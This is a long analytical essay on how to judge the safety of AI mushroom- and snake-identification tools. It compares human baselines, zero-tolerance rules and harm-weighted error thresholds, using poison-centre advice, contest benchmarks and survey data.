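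Comparing an app with what people would otherwise do can mislead, because the app can help to destroy the alternative. A council that wants to save an inspector's salary could point to a free app, and once the mushroom inspection station had closed, the app would look good compared with what was left. VAPKO's petition *Sauver le contrôle des champignons* asks the Swiss parliament to make stations compulsory in every canton again. At the time of Swissinfo's report, the government saw no need for this because it regards eating one's own mushrooms as a private matter. If a country can restore a good alternative cheaply, comparing an app with its neglected version sets the standard too low.

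### When the tool changes who takes the risk

The argument so far assumes that the same people would take the risk with or without the tool. Its most serious weakness is that a tool may lead others to take a risk they would have avoided. Suppose 1,000 people eat wild mushrooms on a guess and 10 of them fall ill each year. An app halves the risk, so 5 fall ill. If 2,000 cautious people also start picking because of the app, at the same halved risk, another 10 fall ill. Total poisonings rise from 10 to 15 a year, even though each meal is safer than one chosen by guessing.

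The total number of poisonings can stay the same while different people are harmed. With 1,000 newcomers instead of 2,000, there are still 10 poisonings, but half of them happen to people who would otherwise have been safe. Whether that is worse than 10 poisonings among people who were already taking the risk is partly a moral question.

Medical AI tools may draw people away from a better alternative. Rowe cites a British survey in which one in seven people had used a chatbot instead of seeing their doctor, only a quarter of them because of waiting times. Many of the rest could presumably have had an appointment. One in five people who used AI for health advice decided against seeing a professional because of the chatbot's advice. Rowe takes this as a reason to improve the advice. It is also what one would expect if chatbots were replacing doctors for some patients, though some of those who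 decided against seeing a professional were no doubt right to do so.

Carey Goldberg, who wrote a book on medical AI with Kohane, raised a related worry on the Microsoft Research podcast that better-off and better-connected people are the most likely to use AI for their health. These people are also more likely to have a doctor. If Goldberg is right, an evaluator who assumes that the typical user has nowhere else to go will overstate AI's benefit.

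Supporters of this comparison can reply that these effects are measurable. The comparison has to cover everyone who could get the tool, including people who had never picked a mushroom, and count total harm instead of errors per photograph. Researchers could offer an app to some randomly chosen towns before others and compare calls to the poison centre per head. The count would include calls about new foragers and people who had stopped going to the inspector. A before-and-after count in one country would not be enough. Swissinfo reported about 200 more poisonings or suspected cases than at the same point in the previous year, but a good mushroom season could explain such a rise as easily as station closures or apps.

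The trial of chatbots against Google shows that at least part of this comparison is practical. But its participants worked through assigned scenarios, so it could not detect whether chatbots led people to take risks they otherwise wouldn't have or kept them from seeing a doctor.

Serious mushroom poisonings are rare, so a trial would have to be very large. If 10 in every 100,000 people suffered one in a season and an app cut that to 5, a trial would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised whole towns. A developer could learn something much sooner by asking users, before showing them the app's answer, what they would do with the mushroom without the app. People may not predict their own behaviour well, but if most said they would throw it away, comparing the app with a lay user's guess would be hard to defend.

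## The case for accepting no dangerous errors

Poison centres and food agencies have to advise foragers now, without waiting for trials of that size, and several advise against trusting AI. On Helsenorge, Norway's public health website, the Norwegian Poisons Information Centre tells people never to use AI to identify mushrooms for eating, in advice updated in June 2026. *Cueillette de champignons* (Leduc, 2026) quotes similar advice from the French agency ANSES, which tells people not to eat a mushroom they identified with a phone app. Tox Info Suisse (2023), the Swiss poison centre, advises against eating wild mushrooms that only an app has identified, because mix-ups can be fatal. Unlike the Norwegian advice, the Swiss wording leaves room for using an app as a first guess before an inspector sees the basket.

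In November 2021, Ledoux asked the French government in a written question, *Intoxications suite à la cueillette des champignons*, whether it planned to check mushroom identification apps. The health ministry replied in February 2022 that it did not. It argued that checking the apps would give them official credit, even though no recognition algorithm offers "absolute safety". It recommended that foragers with any doubt show their harvest to a pharmacist.

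Xu Peng, a computer scientist at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, makes the same point in the CCTV report by 张. He says that an AI model works with probabilities, and that its chance of being right, though now very high, will never be 100 percent. He therefore advises strongly against using AI when a life is at stake, and his argument would still apply if the apps improved greatly.

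The American consumer group Public Citizen objects mainly to what a photograph leaves out. In the group's *Mushrooming Risk*, research director Rick Claypool, himself a forager, argues that nothing replaces finding, seeing, smelling and touching the mushroom where it grows. Experienced foragers also check whether the flesh changes colour when cut and which kind of wood the mushroom grows on. Claypool went too far in writing that AI tools could consider only a mushroom's immediate appearance, since the Danish model described earlier already used habitat and month. But a beginner may not know which details to supply.

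Public Citizen wants companies to measure error rates before release and disclose them, remind users constantly that AI makes mistakes, and pay for the harm that wrong answers cause, but it does not ask for a ban.

### A meal against a liver

The argument for zero tolerance is that a forager who throws away a mushroom loses only a meal, while one who eats a dangerous lookalike can suffer permanent harm. Once amatoxins have caused sudden liver failure, only a transplant can save the patient, according to Dimitrova and colleagues. The deadly webcap, which grows among edible trumpet chanterelles in Norway, damages the kidneys. Helsenorge warns that symptoms take at least 36 hours to appear and that severe kidney failure often follows within two weeks.

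A case from Wuhan shows how fast the damage can develop. *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU，专家：不采、不买、不吃野生蘑菇* (2026), from the *People's Daily* health app (人民日报健康客户端), reports that a family of three picked mushrooms on a hill outside the city and photographed them for an AI, which gave no warning. All three were poisoned. One child arrived at hospital with only slightly abnormal liver tests, but overnight one group of liver enzymes rose from 1.5 to 10 times the normal level, and it later passed 100 times. The child survived after doctors filtered the toxin from the blood and replaced the plasma.

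The Wuhan parents said they had picked mushrooms for years and used the AI as an extra check, so they might have eaten these anyway. Public Citizen describes an Ohio man who needed emergency treatment in 2022 after an app told him that the deadly *Amanita* in his garden was edible. He was sure he would not have picked it without his phone. His case supports zero tolerance better than theirs does, because the app created the risk.

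The poisoning statistics are weaker evidence. Leduc reports that the Bordeaux poison centre recorded 211 mushroom poisonings in its region in October 2026, up from 74 a year earlier, and blames phone apps for the increase. But the figures do not separate people who used an app from those who did not, and a good mushroom season could also raise them. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, writes more cautiously that French specialists suspect AI.

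Even if every premise is true, the argument supports a very strict limit on dangerous errors, not a limit of zero. A forager who thinks eating one deadly mushroom is as bad as throwing away 100,000 safe ones has reason to eat a cleared mushroom once its chance of being deadly falls below 1 in 100,000. The tool with 95 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity exceeds that limit, because 1 in 785 of its cleared mushrooms were deadly. A tool with the same specificity that missed only 1 in 2,600 deadly mushrooms would meet it. To reach zero, the forager would have to give the meal no value or treat death as infinitely bad, and then could not justify even the small risk of dying on the drive to the wood.

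Supporters of a ban give the more practical answer that foragers do not know how often an app misses the deadly species in their own wood, and a poison centre cannot list every app's error rate in a brochure. "Never" is a sensible rule for people who do not know the odds, but this defence justifies a ban only until someone measures them.

The argument does not apply to moles, because an app that must never miss a melanoma would have to send every user to a dermatologist.

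### Tools that may warn but never clear

A regulator that accepts no dangerous errors could ban all use, allow tools that warn about dangerous mushrooms but never clear one as safe, or let a tool clear mushrooms after it has shown no dangerous misses in a test. Magali Labadie, who heads the Bordeaux centre, wants to ban apps for validating a harvest, according to Leduc. Taken literally, her proposal would allow a tool that only gives warnings.

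A warn-only tool may answer "deadly" or "cannot tell", but never "safe", so by definition it has no dangerous misses. However, users may treat the lack of a warning as permission, as the Wuhan family apparently did.

Suppose 100 foragers each hold a deadly mushroom, and a tool warns 95 of them. If the other 5 all take the lack of a warning to mean their mushrooms are safe, they eat them. The tool then reduces poisonings only if more than 5 of the 100 would have eaten their mushrooms without it. If nobody takes the lack of a warning to mean a mushroom is safe, the tool can only help, because the 5 who weren't warned do what they would have done anyway.

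Many apps attach their warnings to species names, so a wrong name can remove the warning. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *gare aux applis tueuses* describes a test at the Paris poison centre, where staff ran photographs from worried callers through two apps. The staff acknowledged that the apps flag some species as deadly, but considered this insufficient because the apps misidentified the species more than half the time.

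Naming an edible species can also suggest that a mushroom is safe to eat. In *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation*, a version of his report for the magazine *FUNGI*, Claypool (2024) describes how Google Lens identified a toxic mushroom as the edible parasol and rated it "Choice edible". A couple ate a whole pan of them and were ill for hours. Claypool concludes that apps should never attach an edibility rating to an AI's identification. But anyone given the name could still look up whether parasols are edible, so a strict warn-only tool would have to withhold the names of edible species as well.

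An identification tool would also have to be careful with descriptions. In early 2024, Claypool tried several mushroom chatbots, which usually refused to identify a mushroom and told users to consult an expert. But one, GPT Mycology, described a photograph of the deadly galerina as showing gills free from the stem and no ring. Both details were wrong, and together they could lead a beginner to mistake the mushroom for an edible species that grows in the same places. Today's models are much better at interpreting pictures, but a tool's description can still lead a user to the wrong name.

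Developers could make a warn-only tool safer by having it warn more often, but the extra warnings may harm other people. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that thousands of people, anxious after a quick AI search, have been overloading French poison centres' phone lines since the summer. The title suggests that some callers want to know whether eating something mouldy is serious. A mushroom tool that alarmed most of its users could add to these calls, and someone who had eaten a death cap might wait longer for an answer.

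### Why a test cannot show zero misses

A tool can get a perfect score on a test of any length and still have a miss rate above zero. Letting it clear mushrooms as safe to eat once it has shown no dangerous misses is therefore a less workable compromise than it sounds.

Call the tool's true miss rate *p*. It catches any one harmful mushroom with probability 1 − *p*, and it catches *n* unrelated ones in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how high *p* could be before a perfect score became a 1-in-20 event:

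(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So after *n* trials without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate, *p*, is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

| Harmful mushrooms tested, with no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
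| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Showing that a tool's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmful mushrooms without a single miss. Safe mushrooms do not count towards the total. If testers used mushrooms submitted by foragers and 2 percent were deadly, they would need 1.5 million mushrooms. Even if all 2,041 observations in the FungiTastic test set were harmful and a tool caught every one, the result would only show a miss rate below about 1 in 680.

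The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten photographs of the same death cap don't count as ten independent trials. According to the Sentinel-Times article *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, accuracy falls sharply when undergrowth hides part of the mushroom, the light is poor or the mushroom is still a young button. The result also no longer strictly applies once the developer changes the model.

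Requiring a perfect score can favour the worse tool. A tool that misses 1 harmful mushroom in 100,000 has a 74 percent chance of making no misses on a test of 30,000 harmful mushrooms. A tool that misses 100 times as many, or 1 in 1,000, has the same chance on a test of 300. If the regulator requires only "no misses", a developer has the best chance of passing by testing as little as possible.

The regulator can fix this by setting the size of the test, but that amounts to choosing a miss rate it will accept. It might then also allow an occasional miss in a longer test. With one miss among *n* harmful mushrooms, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.7/*n*, so a test could still show a rate below 1 in 10,000 if the tool missed only one of roughly 47,000.

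### Experts could not meet the standard either

Opponents of zero tolerance object that it would rule out human experts too. In Food Safety News' *Hundreds poisoned by mushrooms in France*, Yuri Bruinen de Bruin of Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment warns that "even experienced collectors can be mistaken". Certified inspectors may well do better than collectors, but nobody has shown that they never miss a poisonous mushroom.

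Norway allows a direct comparison with AI because people there can send phone photographs of mushrooms to a human inspector. *Poisonous Mushrooms in Norway* (2026), a brochure from the public health institute Folkehelseinstituttet, includes the Poisons Information Centre's warning against AI alongside its recommendation of Digital soppkontroll, an app in which certified experts review users' pictures. The brochure gives no reason for treating the two differently.

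The experts' qualifications do not prove a very low miss rate. Norges sopp- og nyttevekstforbund's *Årsberetning 2023* (2024), the annual report of the association that runs the app, describes an oral test in which candidates have 30 minutes to identify 30 mushrooms and say whether each is edible. In 2023, 48 of 64 candidates passed. Inspectors must renew their certificates every five years. Even if all 30 mushrooms in the test were poisonous and a candidate recognized every one as poisonous, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on that candidate's miss rate at about 1 in 10.

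The service's record is longer but still falls far short. From 2019 to 2023, its inspectors checked about 270,800 mushrooms and classed 1,076 as very poisonous. If they had missed none, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 1 in 360. These counts cannot show whether they missed any, because a deadly mushroom that an inspector cleared would be counted as harmless. In 2023, the busiest of those years, inspectors found 462 very poisonous mushrooms, and at that rate they would need 65 years to reach 30,000.

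The need to handle the specimen also cannot explain the difference, since both the inspectors and the AI work from photographs. Legal responsibility is not an obvious explanation either, because inspectors at the association's physical stations are supposed to make clear that users are responsible for what they choose to eat.

The inspectors' working rules provide a better reason. Norges sopp- og nyttevekstforbund's *Retningslinjer for soppkontroll 2024* (2024) requires the app's inspectors to reject every mushroom they cannot clearly identify as one of a limited list of edible species. They therefore reject an unfamiliar mushroom even if nobody knows what it is. They must normally also reject pictures that show several species or several mushrooms. They can ask for more photographs and consult colleagues on duty in a shared channel.

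Many apps, by contrast, rank possible species by probability but show the user a single name without indicating how uncertain it is, as the Sentinel-Times explains. This justifies trusting the inspectors more than such an app, even when both see the same photograph. A permanent ban on AI would still be unjustified, because a developer could build a tool that follows the inspectors' rules, and testers could compare its misses with theirs. Until someone builds and tests such a tool, the Centre has good reason to recommend one service with known rules and to warn against "AI" in general, since the term covers everything from specialised apps to chatbots.

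The health department in the Australian state of Victoria avoids the inconsistency by applying zero tolerance to people as well. It warns against picking wild mushrooms anywhere in the state and tells people to buy them from supermarkets or greengrocers instead. Deng Youping, the paediatrician who spoke about the Wuhan case, goes further and advises people not to pick, buy or eat wild mushrooms.

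France and Norway do not go that far. According to ANSES's *Mushroom picking*, 1,363 people in mainland France contacted a poison centre with symptoms after eating mushrooms in the second half of 2024, and three of them died. ANSES still advises foragers who are unsure to have a pharmacist or mycology association check their harvest. Neither pharmacists nor associations can guarantee safety, so an agency that accepts their checks needs a reason other than the possibility of error to reject an app, such as evidence that the app misses more deadly mushrooms than they do, or that nobody has measured how many it misses.

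## The case for setting a limit on harm instead of matching people

Supporters of a limit on harm want to decide how much risk is acceptable before judging any adviser, human or machine. They would decide how bad each kind of error is, work out the highest chance of harm worth taking, and clear a mushroom only if its chance of being harmful is lower than that. An agency that trusts inspectors but not apps could more easily defend its position if it first decided how much risk it accepts from either.

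For supporters, the main advantage of a limit on harm is that it does not depend on how well people perform. If the best inspectors missed one death cap in 20, many foragers relying on an AI that matched them would still be poisoned. An AI ten times worse than the inspectors might still be safe enough if they missed only one in ten million. The limit also stays the same when good inspectors retire or evaluators recruit different experts.

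### From the costs of errors to a threshold

Suppose a forager holds a mushroom that is harmful with probability *p*. A dangerous miss causes a loss of C_miss, a false alarm causes a loss of C_alarm, and we assume that a correct answer causes no loss.

1. Clearing the mushroom is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of clearing it is *p* × C_miss.
2. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − *p*) × C_alarm.
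3. Clearing is the better choice when *p* × C_miss < (1 − *p*) × C_alarm.
4. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (C_alarm + C_miss) < C_alarm.

The forager should therefore clear the mushroom only if

*p* < C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the units don't matter. If one dangerous miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 percent. If it is as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the threshold is 1/100,001, or about 0.001 percent. A mushroom with a 0.2 percent chance of being deadly is well below the first threshold but about 200 times the second.

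Evaluators can use the same harm values to judge a whole tool. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 mushrooms, 20 of them deadly, and measures harm in wasted mushrooms, so each false alarm counts as 1.

| Tool | Dangerous misses | False alarms | Total cost at 100 to 1 | Total cost at 100,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything edible | 20 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 95% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 1 | 196 | 296 | 100,196 |
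| Calls everything deadly | 0 | 980 | 980 | 980 |

The 95/80 tool does the least harm of the three options at any ratio between about 10 to 1 and 784 to 1, including 100 to 1. At 100,000 to 1, the forager does better to throw everything away. An evaluator could add a mushroom inspector as a fourth row and calculate the inspector's harm the same way.

### Contests that charge more for dangerous mistakes

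FungiCLEF, the yearly mushroom-recognition contest, adopted a harm ratio of 100 to 1 in 2023. Under the rules in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, by Picek, Šulc and colleagues, a model gets 100 penalty points for calling a poisonous species edible and 1 for calling an edible species poisonous. It gets none on this measure for confusing two edible species or two poisonous ones. The points are averaged over observations, where an observation is one find with all its photographs. Picek and colleagues use the same weights in the FungiTastic benchmark.

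The winning model of 2023 classified 5.31 percent of the poisonous finds as edible and 2.05 percent of the edible ones as poisonous, for a penalty of 0.153. Those three figures imply that about 2.5 percent of the finds were poisonous. In every 10,000 finds, the model made about 13 dangerous misses and 200 false alarms, and the misses accounted for 87 percent of its penalty. If both errors had carried the same penalty, the false alarms would have accounted for most of the total.

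Under the same weights in 2024, the winning entry was less accurate than the late model from Chiu and colleagues but safer, with a penalty of 0.070 compared with 0.165. A model with no false alarms would get a penalty of 0.070 for 7 misses in 10,000 finds, and 0.165 for between 16 and 17 misses.

The winners deliberately gave up a little accuracy for safety. In *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*, Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer describe a step they added after the model ranked the possible species. If the model's confidence in any poisonous species was more than a tenth of its confidence in the top species, they moved that poisonous species to the top. On the validation images, this cut the penalty from 0.181 to 0.076, while the share of wrong names rose only from 41.0 to 41.6 percent.

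An earlier, under-tuned version of the more accurate model did much worse. Chiu and colleagues entered it in the contest after trouble with the submission platform, and it named 60.9 percent of the private test finds correctly, with a penalty of 1.604. A model that called every mushroom poisonous would have had a penalty below 1.

FungiCLEF's official ranking weakened the incentive to be safe because it added the share of wrong names to the danger penalty. On the private test images, the winners' model had a penalty of 0.090 and 31.1 percent wrong names, for a total of 0.401. The later model from Chiu's team had a penalty of 0.129 and 21.6 percent wrong names, for a total of 0.345. The more dangerous model got the better, lower total because every wrong name counted as a full point, even if it was harmless.

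FungiCLEF has since dropped the danger penalty. After the 2024 contest, Picek and colleagues proposed turning to rare species with few training images. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025* reports that the next edition ranked entries by how often the right species was among a model's five best guesses. The winner scored 78.9 percent. Janouskova, Matas and Picek reasoned that experts could use the five guesses as a shortlist. A list that put the right deadly species fifth, below four edible ones, would have counted as a success but would not be much help to a forager. In 2026, LifeCLEF, the wider programme that runs these contests, held five challenges, none on identifying mushrooms or snakes. FungiTastic's *Evaluation Protocols* still include the test that weights mistakes by their seriousness as an option.

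SnakeCLEF, a sister contest on snakes, used much milder weights. Picek, Chamidullin and colleagues, in *Overview of SnakeCLEF 2023*, give them as follows.

| Mistake | Cost |
|---|---|
| Harmless snake given the name of another harmless species | 1 |
| Harmless snake called venomous | 2 |
| Venomous snake given the name of another venomous species | 2 |
| Venomous snake called harmless | 5 |

Unlike the mushroom penalty, these weights penalize mixing up two venomous species, which makes sense when the choice of antivenom depends on the species. The winning team, Hu, Wang and colleagues, adapted to the weights much as the mushroom winners did. In *Watch out Venomous Snake Species* (2023), when their model was unsure, they classified the snake as venomous if any of the model's five best guesses was venomous. Their score on the contest's other measure, which combines species accuracy with the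 same kinds of confusion and has a maximum of 100, rose from 91.98 to 93.65. The 2024 edition kept the same weights.

### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers use the same idea in decision curve analysis. They start with the lowest risk at which a patient would accept treatment or a further test, and calculate the harm ratio from it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. For him, a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because 1/(1 + 4) is 20 percent. A threshold of 5 percent would imply a ratio of 19 to 1.

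The threshold, *p*ₜ, then determines how heavily false alarms count against a test:

Net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)

TP is the number of harmful items that the test flags, FP the number of false alarms, and *n* the number of items tested. The last factor is the inverse of the harm ratio, so at 100 to 1 each false alarm cancels a hundredth of the benefit of catching one poisonous mushroom. The 95/80 tool has a net benefit of 19/1,000 − 196/1,000 × 1/100, or about 0.017. Calling everything deadly scores about 0.010, and calling everything edible scores 0. The cost table ranks the three options in the same order, because it measures the harm that remains and net benefit measures the harm prevented.

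The idea is more than a century old. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces it to the American philosopher Peirce, who took the profits from correct alarms and subtracted the losses from false ones. The curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds, is a modern addition. According to *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a tool adds clinical value when it beats both treating everyone and treating no one, neither of which is a human baseline.

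This test gives a clear answer for a melanoma app that just meets Alam's minimum figures, and it doesn't need any dermatologist's score. Among the general public, the app raises about 210 false alarms per melanoma caught, so it is better than flagging nobody if a missed melanoma is more than about 210 times as bad as an unnecessary visit to a dermatologist. If a miss is more than about 16,000 times as bad, sending everyone to a dermatologist is better than using the app. Among moles that a doctor already suspects, the app is better than flagging none if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

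### Who sets the harm ratio

The harm ratio is the weakest part of this approach. The FungiCLEF organisers state their ratio of 100 to 1 without deriving it from the harm poisoning causes. They were more open about the snake penalties. Picek and colleagues wrote that they had chosen the figures for illustration and did not claim that these reflected real risks. They also assumed that one antivenom works against every venomous snake and does no serious harm to someone who doesn't need it, but there are hundreds of antivenoms, and an unneeded dose can cause a severe allergic reaction or even death.

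The snake penalties are far from a safe rule for someone deciding whether to seek treatment, because they favor the answer "harmless" at a risk few people with a bite would accept. Suppose a model must choose between one venomous species and one harmless one. Wrongly calling the snake harmless carries a penalty of 5, and wrongly calling it venomous carries a penalty of 2, so "harmless" is the better answer whenever the chance of venom is below 2/7, or about 29 percent.

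The mushroom ratio is higher but probably still far too low for death caps. If a safe mushroom is worth 2 euros, a ratio of 100 to 1 puts the cost of a poisoning at 200 euros, which might be reasonable for an evening of vomiting but not for a destroyed liver. FungiTastic labels every inedible species as poisonous, so the same weight applies to bitter mushrooms and deadly ones. It would be more sensible to weight each species separately, with perhaps 10 for an unpalatable mushroom and 100,000 or more for a death cap.

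*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Supporters can answer that evaluators often need only a range. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* examines a model that flags suspicious cell samples at thresholds from 5 to 30 percent. A missed cancer counts for 19 times as much as sending a sample for expert review at the 5 percent threshold, and 2.33 times as much at 30 percent. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) develops scores that average a model's performance over only such a range. The ordinary Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from what happened, averages over every threshold, including ones that nobody would use.

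A range of ratios is enough if every ratio in it leads to the same decision about the tool. The 95/80 tool was the best choice at ratios from about 10 to 784. If foragers' ratios run from 1,000 to 1,000,000, all of them should reject it, and they don't need to agree on a figure. If their ratios run from 100 to 100,000, some should use it and others should not, so a regulator who makes one rule for everyone has to overrule some foragers.

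Letting foragers choose their own ratio works only if they eat alone. The child in Wuhan did not choose how much risk to take. A regulator may also care about the total harm, not just the risk per mushroom. If an app clears ten million mushrooms a year and 1 in 100,000 of them is deadly, people will cook about 100 deadly mushrooms a year, even though each decision to eat looked worthwhile.

Skates's proposal to the FDA panel was to infer the ratio from how dermatologists trade missed cancers against false alarms. That would at least rest on evidence, but it brings back the human baseline because it assumes that dermatologists strike the right balance.

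### Trusting a very small probability

Even with an agreed ratio, the rule works only if the tool's probabilities are right. A tool is well calibrated if, among the mushrooms it gives a 1 percent chance of being deadly, about 1 percent are. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* notes that any gap between the predicted and true probabilities lowers net benefit. At very small probabilities, a gap can be disastrous and hard to see. If a tool reports a 0.0005 percent chance that a mushroom is deadly and the true chance is 0.05 percent, a forager using a ratio of 100,000 to 1 will eat it, even though the expected harm is 50 times the benefit.

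The 2024 FungiCLEF winners' experiment suggests that their model's confidence scores were not accurate probabilities. With a harm ratio of 100 to 1 and only two possible species, one edible and one poisonous, the best rule would be to choose the poisonous one whenever its probability is more than a hundredth of the other's. Wolf and colleagues tried cut-offs of a half, a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth, and found that a tenth gave the lowest penalty. At a twentieth, the extra false alarms already outweighed the misses they prevented. The presence of many species complicates the comparison, but a developer who put such scores into the formula would probably get the wrong threshold. The winners instead tuned the cut-off on test images, which is possible at 1 percent because errors are common enough to count.

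By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 cleared mushrooms, none of them harmful, to support a limit of 1 percent, and about 300,000 to support a limit of 0.001 percent. These can be ordinary finds, because the count covers everything the tool clears, and most of that is safe. But someone has to identify every one of them, and a single wrong label could decide the result. The private test set of FungiCLEF 2023 had 45,021 finds. Even if a tool had cleared them all and all had been harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harmful mushrooms would still be nearly seven times the 0.001 percent limit.

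Species missing from the training data are a further problem, because a model can give them only the names of species it was trained on. In the public test set of FungiCLEF 2023, roughly 30 percent of finds belonged to such species. Picek and colleagues tested ways of detecting them in FungiTastic. Given one photograph of a new species and one of a familiar species, the best method would rank the new one as more unfamiliar about 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If the method misses a deadly mushroom, the model may identify it as an edible species by a comfortable margin.

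The probability that a mushroom is deadly also depends on where the forager is. If deadly mushrooms are ten times as common in one wood as in the place where the developer calibrated the tool, the odds that any given mushroom is deadly are ten times as high, and a reported 0.5 percent should be about 5 percent. Snake recognition results from one region can also be a poor guide to another. In SnakeCLEF 2023, the top three models had nearly equal total penalties for errors in Central America, from 239 to 260, but in India their totals ranged from 648 to 1,363.

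Good calibration would at least make a tool cautious when a photograph doesn't show enough to identify the mushroom. If a picture shows only a white cap and stem, and 2 percent of mushrooms that look like that are deadly, a well-calibrated tool would report a risk of about 2 percent. It could not call the mushroom safe at either ratio, but it could prompt the user for a picture of the base.

### The price of "I don't know"

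Asking for another picture is a form of abstention, and a harm limit has to set a penalty for abstaining. Without one, the best tool is one that never answers. If the penalty is as large as the one for a dangerous miss, the tool will label doubtful mushrooms poisonous instead.

FungiCLEF's danger penalty came close to the second mistake. As Wolf and colleagues explain, it treated "unknown" as edible, so a model that answered "unknown" for a poisonous mushroom received the full 100-point penalty. This is reasonable if foragers take the absence of a warning as permission to eat. But the winners responded by making their model much less likely to answer "unknown" when its best guess was poisonous. FungiCLEF 2023 also had a separate score for biologists looking for new species. According to Picek and colleagues, the penalty on that score was 10 points for failing to recognise an unknown species,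 1 for confusing two known species and 0.1 for a needless "unknown". Those penalties suit someone collecting records, but they don't account for the danger of eating a misidentified mushroom.

For a forager, the loss from an answer depends on what happens next. Suppose a wasted mushroom counts as a loss of 1, a dangerous miss as 100,000, and the short trip to a free inspector after "I don't know" as 0.2 per mushroom. Assume the inspector makes no mistakes.

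- Clearing is better than going to the inspector if *p* × 100,000 < 0.2, so the tool should clear a mushroom only below 0.0002 percent.
- Flagging is better than going to the inspector if (1 − *p*) × 1 < 0.2, so the tool should tell the forager to throw a mushroom away only above 80 percent.
- Between those limits, it should send the forager to the inspector.

The clearing threshold was 0.001 percent without an inspector, and having one nearby makes it five times stricter. Taking mushrooms to the inspector can also be better than using a tool that passed based on the ratio alone. At 100 to 1, the 95/80 tool had a total loss of 296 per 1,000 mushrooms, compared with 200 for taking all 1,000 to the inspector.

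In Stallikon on a Sunday evening, after the station has closed, "I don't know" may mean throwing the mushrooms away. Abstaining is then as bad as a false alarm, and the tool should go back to clearing or flagging at 0.001 percent. A harm limit that includes abstention therefore does depend on people, because it matters whether someone better can look at the mushroom, but the tool doesn't have to match that person's error rate.

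## How often people and AI misidentify mushrooms and plants

The inspector who never makes mistakes was a simplifying assumption. To apply any of the four standards, an evaluator needs to know how often real foragers, inspectors and AI systems misidentify species. Much of the evidence on people is indirect, such as what foragers bring to inspection stations.

### What inspectors find in foragers' baskets

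In one season in the mid-2010s, Swiss inspectors removed mushrooms unfit to eat from 40 percent of around 20,000 harvests. They found poisonous mushrooms in 15 percent of all harvests and lethal ones in 2 to 3 percent, according to Swissinfo's *Mushroom poisoning on the rise in Switzerland*. *Mushroom Poisoning* reports slightly lower figures for inspection stations in French-speaking Switzerland in 2014, where 12.5 percent of 4,504 harvests contained a poisonous species and 1.7 percent a lethal one.

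Norwegian inspectors found far fewer. In one year in the mid-2010s, 300 of the about 12,000 people who visited the Norwegian mushroom association's stands (2.5 percent) had poisonous mushrooms in their baskets, according to newsinenglish.no's *Money ran out for mushroom control, over protests*. The gap may come more from what each country counts as poisonous than from how well its foragers know mushrooms.

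None of these figures measures how often lay foragers misidentify mushrooms. People go to an inspector partly because they are unsure, so a basket may hold 30 chanterelles the forager knows well and one white mushroom they would never have eaten without asking. If the white one is a destroying angel, the harvest counts as lethal even though the forager made no mistake. Confident foragers bias the figures in the opposite direction, because someone who is certain that a death cap is edible cooks it without consulting an inspector, and the error goes unrecorded.

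The figures also count baskets instead of mushrooms. If each mushroom had an independent 0.3 percent chance of being poisonous, about 14 percent of baskets with 50 mushrooms would contain at least one poisonous mushroom. A dangerous-miss rate also needs to include the harmful mushrooms that foragers recognised and left in the wood. Two foragers could each bring one death cap to the station with very different miss rates. If the first recognised and left 20 others and the second found no others, the first missed 1 in 21 and the second missed the only one they found.

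Two to 3 percent of 20,000 harvests means that inspectors see 400 to 600 baskets containing lethal mushrooms in a season. The Swiss poison centre records up to eight death cap poisonings a year, according to Tox Info Suisse's *Symptoms of mushroom poisoning*. The inspectors prevent hundreds of severe poisonings if most people with a lethal mushroom in their basket would have eaten it, but far fewer if most were only asking about a mushroom they already distrusted. Inspectors could easily find out by asking each visitor, before looking into the basket, which of the mushrooms the visitor would have eaten.

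### Lay people with twelve photographs

Schanz and Remmele (2026), in *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, measured lay error more directly by showing the same mushrooms to 747 adults in Germany. A survey company chose the participants to resemble the population in age, sex, education and place of residence. Each person saw photographs of 12 common species, six edible and six toxic or inedible. They tried to name each species and classed it as edible, as inedible or poisonous, or as unknown.

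On average, they correctly named two of the 12 mushrooms, even though the genus alone counted as correct. A quarter of them named none. They did better on edibility, judging 36 percent of the mushrooms correctly. For the six toxic or inedible species, about a third of the answers were right, about half were "unknown" and 13.8 percent were "edible".

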